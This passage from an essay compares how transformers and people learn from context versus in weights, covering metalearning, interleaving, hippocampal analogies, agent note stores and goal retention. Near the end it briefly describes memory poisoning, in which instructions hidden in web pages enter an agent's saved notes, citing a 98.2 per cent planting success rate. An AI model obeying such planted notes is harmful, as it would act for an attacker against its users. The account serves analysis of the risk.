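When the two kinds of trial came in separate halves, people who saw the varied pictures first were better at applying the rule than people who saw the repeated pictures first, and just as good at remembering digits. Transformers lost what they had learned in the first half in either order, another case of catastrophic interference. The benefit for people is clear only for the rule. On a score that combined both abilities, the Bayes factor for an effect of order was 0.97, so the data don't show whether the better order produced more people who could do both.

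Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield also looked at how each learner found the answer. The transformer's first layer linked all seven pairs at once by copying information about each picture to the digit three steps further on, and its second layer picked out the digit that carried information about the middle picture. People linked one picture to one digit. In a test with another 40 people, the screen was blurred except for a small window that they moved with the mouse. Those trained on varied pictures uncovered the matching picture on 84.5 per cent of trials and then moved on to its digit, whereas those trained on repeated pictures uncovered the match on only 43 per cent.

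The striking similarity between the people and the transformers is in their behaviour. The people had 150 training trials, while the transformers had 640,000 training sequences (5,000 steps of 128). The transformers had more because they started from random weights, whereas the people had already spent years looking for rules. The memory test came within minutes of training, so people may have relied on the hippocampus. Their success does not show that anything had entered the slow-learning neocortex.

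Even the rule test involves stored knowledge. When a transformer answers correctly about a new picture, the picture and the digit come from its context, but its tendency to look three steps clockwise is stored in its weights. The same division applies to the model that looks for trains to Lyon.

### Success in context slows learning in weights

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people learn better when related examples come together or in random order. Earlier experiments suggested that the better order depends on the material. When people sort lines by a simple rule, such as "short lines are A", they do better if they see all the A lines before the B lines (a *blocking advantage*). When length and tilt jointly determine the category, they do better with the lines shuffled (an *interleaving advantage*). The effects are fairly small, at 0.47 and 0.33 standard deviations. Many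 psychologists explain them with two learning systems, one for explicit rules and one for gradual association.

Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The Dynamic Interplay Between In-Context and In-Weight Learning*, showed that a single transformer can produce both effects. They made 64 items from two features with eight values each and used 32 of them as examples. A network with random weights could learn only through weight changes, not from examples in its context. It did better with shuffled examples whatever the categories, because a block of B items made it forget the A items.

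They then trained a network on 12,000 small sorting tasks until it could solve a new one from the 32 examples in its context, with its weights frozen. Researchers call this *metalearning*, or learning how to learn. The network now did better when the examples were blocked, and also when a simple rule was available. When the researchers let the weights change again, the network showed both human effects. It solved tasks with a simple rule from context, and its weights hardly changed. On tasks without one, it made errors that changed its weights, and shuffling the examples helped.

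Weights change in proportion to the error, as in the small networks that illustrated interference. Suppose the correct answer is 1. If examples in the context bring the network's answer to 0.9, the error is 0.1. If the network has no examples and answers 0.2, the error is 0.8, and the weights change eight times as much. A network that can get the answer from its context therefore stores less of it in its weights.

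This leads to a trade-off between flexibility and retention. Russin and colleagues randomly blocked the network's attention to some of its examples to mimic a busy working memory. The network generalised worse and made more errors in training, but it remembered more of the material once the examples were gone. In earlier experiments, people who learned with a heavier load on working memory also learned more slowly and retained more. Dupre and Ball's students who came to rely on reminders loosely fit this pattern.

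A harder task tested whether learners could combine what they knew. Each coloured animal had a place on a grid, with its colour setting one coordinate and its species the other. People saw 9 of the 25 combinations and had to infer where the other 16 belonged. In the original human study, 47 of 58 people managed this after blocked training and 36 of 60 after interleaved training. Networks that learned only in their weights mastered the 9 examples but failed on the other 16. Networks with metalearning placed new combinations correctly from context.

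The researchers largely built the blocking advantage into the network, because all the practice tasks were blocked and had simple rules. They also found it in two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, whose training was not designed this way, though they tested those models only on learning from context. Part of the comparison with people is still a prediction, because nobody had tested people on the version of the animal task in which neither feature alone determines a coordinate. The network did better with shuffled examples on that version.

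### Dopamine as a slow teacher

Metalearning also suggests how a brain might acquire a fast learning system. In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in *Nature Neuroscience* that dopamine slowly trains it. Many dopamine cells signal whether a reward was better or worse than expected, and on the older view this signal gradually strengthens whichever action was just rewarded. In the new proposal, the signal also adjusts connections in the prefrontal cortex and linked structures over many tasks, until that network can learn quickly through its firing, without further changes to the connections.

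Wang and colleagues simulated this with a recurrent network that received its last choice and the resulting reward as input. It played many short games with two levers whose payouts changed from game to game, while a reward signal slowly adjusted its weights. After the researchers froze the weights, the network still learned within each new game which lever paid better. It must have done this through its activity, since nothing else could change.

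A fast learner of this kind can exploit regularities in the games it has practised. Suppose that in every game one lever pays out 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent, but the player doesn't know which is which. If the player pulls the left lever and gets nothing, the chance that left is the good one falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the player should switch at once. A simple learner that adjusts only the value of the lever it pulled learns nothing about the other. In the 1940s Harry Harlow found something similar in monkeys. After hundreds of problems, each with a new pair of objects, one of which hid food, they chose correctly from the second trial on.

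The proposal fits the monkeys that searched for a rewarded place well, since they learned the rules over long training and each new place from a single reward. But their prefrontal code for the place faded between cycles, so firing in the recorded areas probably cannot do all of the fast learning. In both the monkeys and the network, the way to get a reward changes quickly, but the goal of getting one is fixed by hunger in the monkeys and by the researchers' training signal in the network.

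### Which part of the brain is like the context

Russin and colleagues compare the context to working memory in the prefrontal cortex, because both guide behaviour through activity, without changing lasting connections. Others compare it to the hippocampus, because a transformer can use information presented only once. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) combines the two comparisons. It matches weights to the neocortex, in-context learning to the hippocampus together with activity spread across the cortex, and fine-tuning to consolidation.

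| | Working memory | Hippocampus | A transformer's context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | About four items | Very many events | Many thousands of tokens |
| Decay | Seconds, unless refreshed | Slow, over days to years | None while the text remains |
| Retrieval | Attended items are ready to use | Part of an event brings back the rest | A query matches keys at every position |
| After the task | Mostly lost | Often kept | Lost unless someone saves it |

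Neither working memory nor the hippocampus matches a transformer's context exactly. Working memory, like a context, does not keep its contents after the task, but it holds far less and fades with time, while an instruction in a context stays exact. The hippocampus is a better match for capacity and retrieval, but a person can remember a conversation the next morning, and a model cannot unless the text is still in its context.

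The combined view works best for an agent that also has a store of saved text. In Leibo and colleagues' model of a person, an observation enters a workspace, a query brings back the most similar memory, a language model completes the pattern to produce an action, and the whole trace goes into the store. In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. If the store returns the memory that she likes apples, she eats the apple. If it also returns a friend's request to save the apple, she probably eats the banana. She does not need a stored memory to avoid eating a plate, because that knowledge is already in the language model's weights. The workspace corresponds to working memory and the store to the hippocampus. This is a theory for modelling social behaviour, and the example illustrates the theory but does not test it.

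Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, suggest a different division of memory, in which the hippocampus stores keys, used to find memories, and the neocortex stores values, which are their content. The keys work like a book's index, which helps a reader find a subject without containing anything about it. The paper's evidence includes an experiment in which rats learned to expect a shock in one cage. A day later they froze only there, but a week later they also froze in a different cage. After a short return to the first cage, they again froze only there, unless they had damage to the hippocampus. Gershman and colleagues think the return supplied the right key for a memory that still existed.

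On this account, the line between hippocampus and neocortex doesn't match the line between context and weights. A transformer's keys and values both come from its context, but training by gradient descent can also be rewritten as a key–value memory, in which each training input is a key and the correction it caused is a value. For example, the network with weights (0.5, 0.5) from the discussion of interference first outputs 1 for the input (1, 1), then learns to output 0 instead of 0.5 for (1, 0). In the rewritten form, it stores the key (1, 0) with the value −0.5. The query (1, 1) matches that key with a score of 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1, so the new output is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as with the changed weights.

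Gershman and colleagues used this to argue that forgetting can be a failure to retrieve. They trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s with about 99 per cent accuracy. After they trained it to tell T-shirts from trousers, its accuracy on the digits dropped to about 9 per cent. When they amplified the traces from the digit training, the network could recognise digits again with no further practice. But they had to know which corrections came from which task, and the final weights alone do not record that. They call their links between transformers and the brain speculative.

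James McClelland, who helped found the theory of complementary learning systems, is similarly cautious. In the abstract of his 2026 ICLR lecture, *Complementary Learning Systems in Brains and Machines*, he says that today's AI systems have complementary learning systems "in a sense". The lecture connects brains and transformers through the modern Hopfield network, which does nearly the same calculation as transformer attention. The network recovers a whole pattern from part of it by comparing the part with every stored pattern and blending the best matches.

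In *From Observation to Intervention*, Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing how brains and models respond to the same kind of experiment, such as altering a stored association, and advise against matching their parts at all. They say that taking part in retrieval is not enough to make a model component an artificial hippocampus. Their approach seems right for goals too, since we can test how a goal responds to interference without deciding which brain area the context resembles.

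### Notes in place of learning

On any of these mappings, ordinary deployed models have no way to move information from context into weights. A developer can train a later version on records of earlier conversations, but the running model has no equivalent of hippocampal replay. In this respect, its memory is much like H.M.'s, though H.M. could still get better at mirror drawing with practice.

Developers make up for this by having an agent write notes to a file or database during one session. In a later session, a program searches the notes for entries similar to the current task and puts them in the model's context. Two such systems are Reflexion, which stores the agent's criticisms of its own failed attempts, and Voyager, which stores programs that worked.

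Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, argue that calling this memory confuses notes with absorbed lessons. The agent as a whole may improve a great deal, but its weights θ are the same after any number of sessions (θ_t = θ_0), so without the notes it is as it was on its first day. They compare the notes to a diary, which helps only a person who opens it, whereas a lesson someone has absorbed is available everywhere.

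They also prove a result about combining concepts. Suppose a field has 50 concepts and the agent must know what follows from each pair, which makes 1,225 pairs. An agent with a store gets every stored pair right and, on other pairs, does no better than some accuracy *a*, however good the examples it retrieves. To reach 90 per cent overall, it has to store at least this share of the pairs:

(0.9 − *a*)/(1 − *a*)

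When *a* = 0.4, the share is 83 per cent, or 1,021 pairs. A learner that adjusts its weights may need far fewer examples if a simple rule governs the pairs and the learner can represent it.

The bound disappears if the model can work out the rule from retrieved examples, so that *a* reaches 0.9, as Xu and colleagues accept. Russin and colleagues' networks could work out the rule from examples in the coloured-animal task, where learning from context generalised to new combinations and learning in weights did not. This is compatible with the proof, because those networks had already been trained on thousands of similar rules, while the proof concerns rules that a model cannot yet infer from examples. The proof also assumes a learner suited to the rule.

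There is also evidence that models can sometimes use experience in their context more flexibly than experience stored in their weights. A language model trained on "X is Y's son" often fails to answer who Y's child is, although it makes the inference easily when the sentence is in its context. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) relates such failures to old experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze. When the rats later became hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the food or water they had earlier ignored. Lampinen and colleagues argue that training in weights tends to store information in a form tied to the task at hand, so an agent trained to reach one object in a maze may not be able to use what it saw on the way to reach another. Their models did better on many such tests when the relevant past experience was put back into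 the context. However, the researchers chose that experience for the models, and a real agent would have to find it itself.

Notes also have practical advantages, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. People can read, correct and delete them, and one user's notes need not affect another's. This openness is also a risk, because an instruction hidden in a web page can get into the notes and affect later sessions. In one attack that Xu and colleagues cite, 98.2 per cent of attempts to plant such content succeeded. If each outside document had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving a harmful note that nobody detects, the chance of at least one such note after 1,000 documents would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent.

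Xu and colleagues do not report an experiment comparing a frontier model with notes to a model with changing weights, where both get the same experience and computing budget. They say their claim about performance would be false in any field where the model with notes consistently matched the other on new combinations. In that case, their point about what changes in each model would still hold, but much of the remaining disagreement would be about the word "memory".

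### Writing chosen experiences into weights

An agent has to choose what to store in its weights, because storing everything would cause interference and storing nothing would leave it with only its notes. Han (2026) tested one way to choose in *EVAF*. The method adds a small set of trainable weights to a model and leaves the original weights fixed. Each new passage gets two scores between 0 and 1, one for how emotionally charged it is and one for how much it surprises the model. The chance of storing the passage is the product of the two scores, so it has to score well on both to be likely to be stored. Scores of 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.81, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09. To store a passage, the method briefly trains the added weights on it, while replaying older passages and penalizing moves far from the starting weights.

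Han tested this on four models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. From a stream of 210 passages, the method typically stored between three and eight. In the main runs, the model predicted the stored passages better after each of the 22 weight updates. Its predictions did not improve when Han switched off the weight changes. This shows that the method wrote something into the weights, but it is weak evidence of broader learning because Han tested the models on passages used in the training.

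Han also gave the models facts about a persona and counted how often they mentioned these facts when the prompt gave no hint of them. GPT-2 did so 54 per cent of the time after consolidation, up from 1 per cent before. The comparison used only four runs, with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points, so the difference was not significant. A retrieval system was better at recognising exact wording. A separate program, not the model, produced the emotional score used to decide what mattered. An animal's brain presumably does this filtering itself, according to the animal's needs.

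Some architectures change weights while they run. In a *fast weight* network, each new input adds the product of its key and value, Δ*M* = *k*ᵀ*v*, to a matrix, and later queries multiply that matrix. Gershman and colleagues note that a simplified form of transformer attention does this, so the same memory can look like context or like weights depending on how one writes the equations. *Test-time training* layers take a small step of gradient descent as the text comes in. If the network resets these weights for each new text, they are weights in the medium sense but last no longer than a context. Xu and colleagues list such layers among the possible parts of a system that keeps learning, but consider reliably updating the largest models an unsolved problem. They suggest that future models may need a design or training that makes such updating safe.

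### From rules and facts to goals

The experiments tested learning of which digit goes with a picture, where a coloured animal belongs and which lever gives a reward. Extending the results to goals requires assuming that models store goals in the same way, which is plausible but untested. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence that language models represent the world is strong, but they leave open whether the models' outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them.

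A prompted instruction is the clearest case of a momentary goal in a model. If the model succeeds because the instruction is in its context, that success creates little training pressure to store the instruction in its weights.

An agent's notes can keep a goal for months. Suppose they include "do not contact this client at weekends", and on a Saturday the agent is asked to send overdue invoices. A search for notes about invoices may not return this one, and the agent then emails the client. The goal is still in the notes, just as Goldman's shopper still wanted cheese, but the agent fails to recall it, like a person who walks past the bakery without remembering the bread. Whether such a note counts as the agent's own standing goal is partly a philosophical question. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can hold a person's standing beliefs if the person always has it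 available and trusts it without question. An agent that may fail to find the note, or may find one planted by a stranger, meets that standard less well.

A trained disposition needs no retrieval step, but a model that always refuses a request may have learned only a response, like a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. Leibo and colleagues draw a related distinction in people between explicit norms, which people can state and attend to, and implicit norms, which repeated experience has built into the neocortex. For example, people follow a norm about how far apart to stand in conversation without being able to put it into words.

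*An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in transformers*, by Ku, Griffiths and Chan, suggests why some aims might end up in weights rather than context. They varied how stable the task was across training prompts and how reliably each prompt identified it. Transformers relied on weights when the task was stable, and on context when the task changed and the prompt identified it reliably. By analogy, training that rewards the same refusal in every conversation should store that refusal in the weights, while training on thousands of different errands should store a readiness to follow whatever errand the prompt describes. The preference for weights or context could also change during training, in different directions on different tasks, so predicting where an aim ends up from the training data alone would be risky.

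The ring task could be adapted to test this by training models towards one aim with varying amounts of repetition, then prompting them for a conflicting aim in situations where the old response no longer serves either aim. The simulated agents that kept heading for an old exit have already shown part of the expected result. Nobody seems to have run the full comparison on both people and language models.

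In transformers, the line between learning from context and learning in weights is fairly clear, because the two respond differently to the same examples. However, a goal kept in notes can last for months without being learned in the weights. The evidence for this line is weaker in people, because the experiments measured behaviour within a single session and could not show which learning system produced it.
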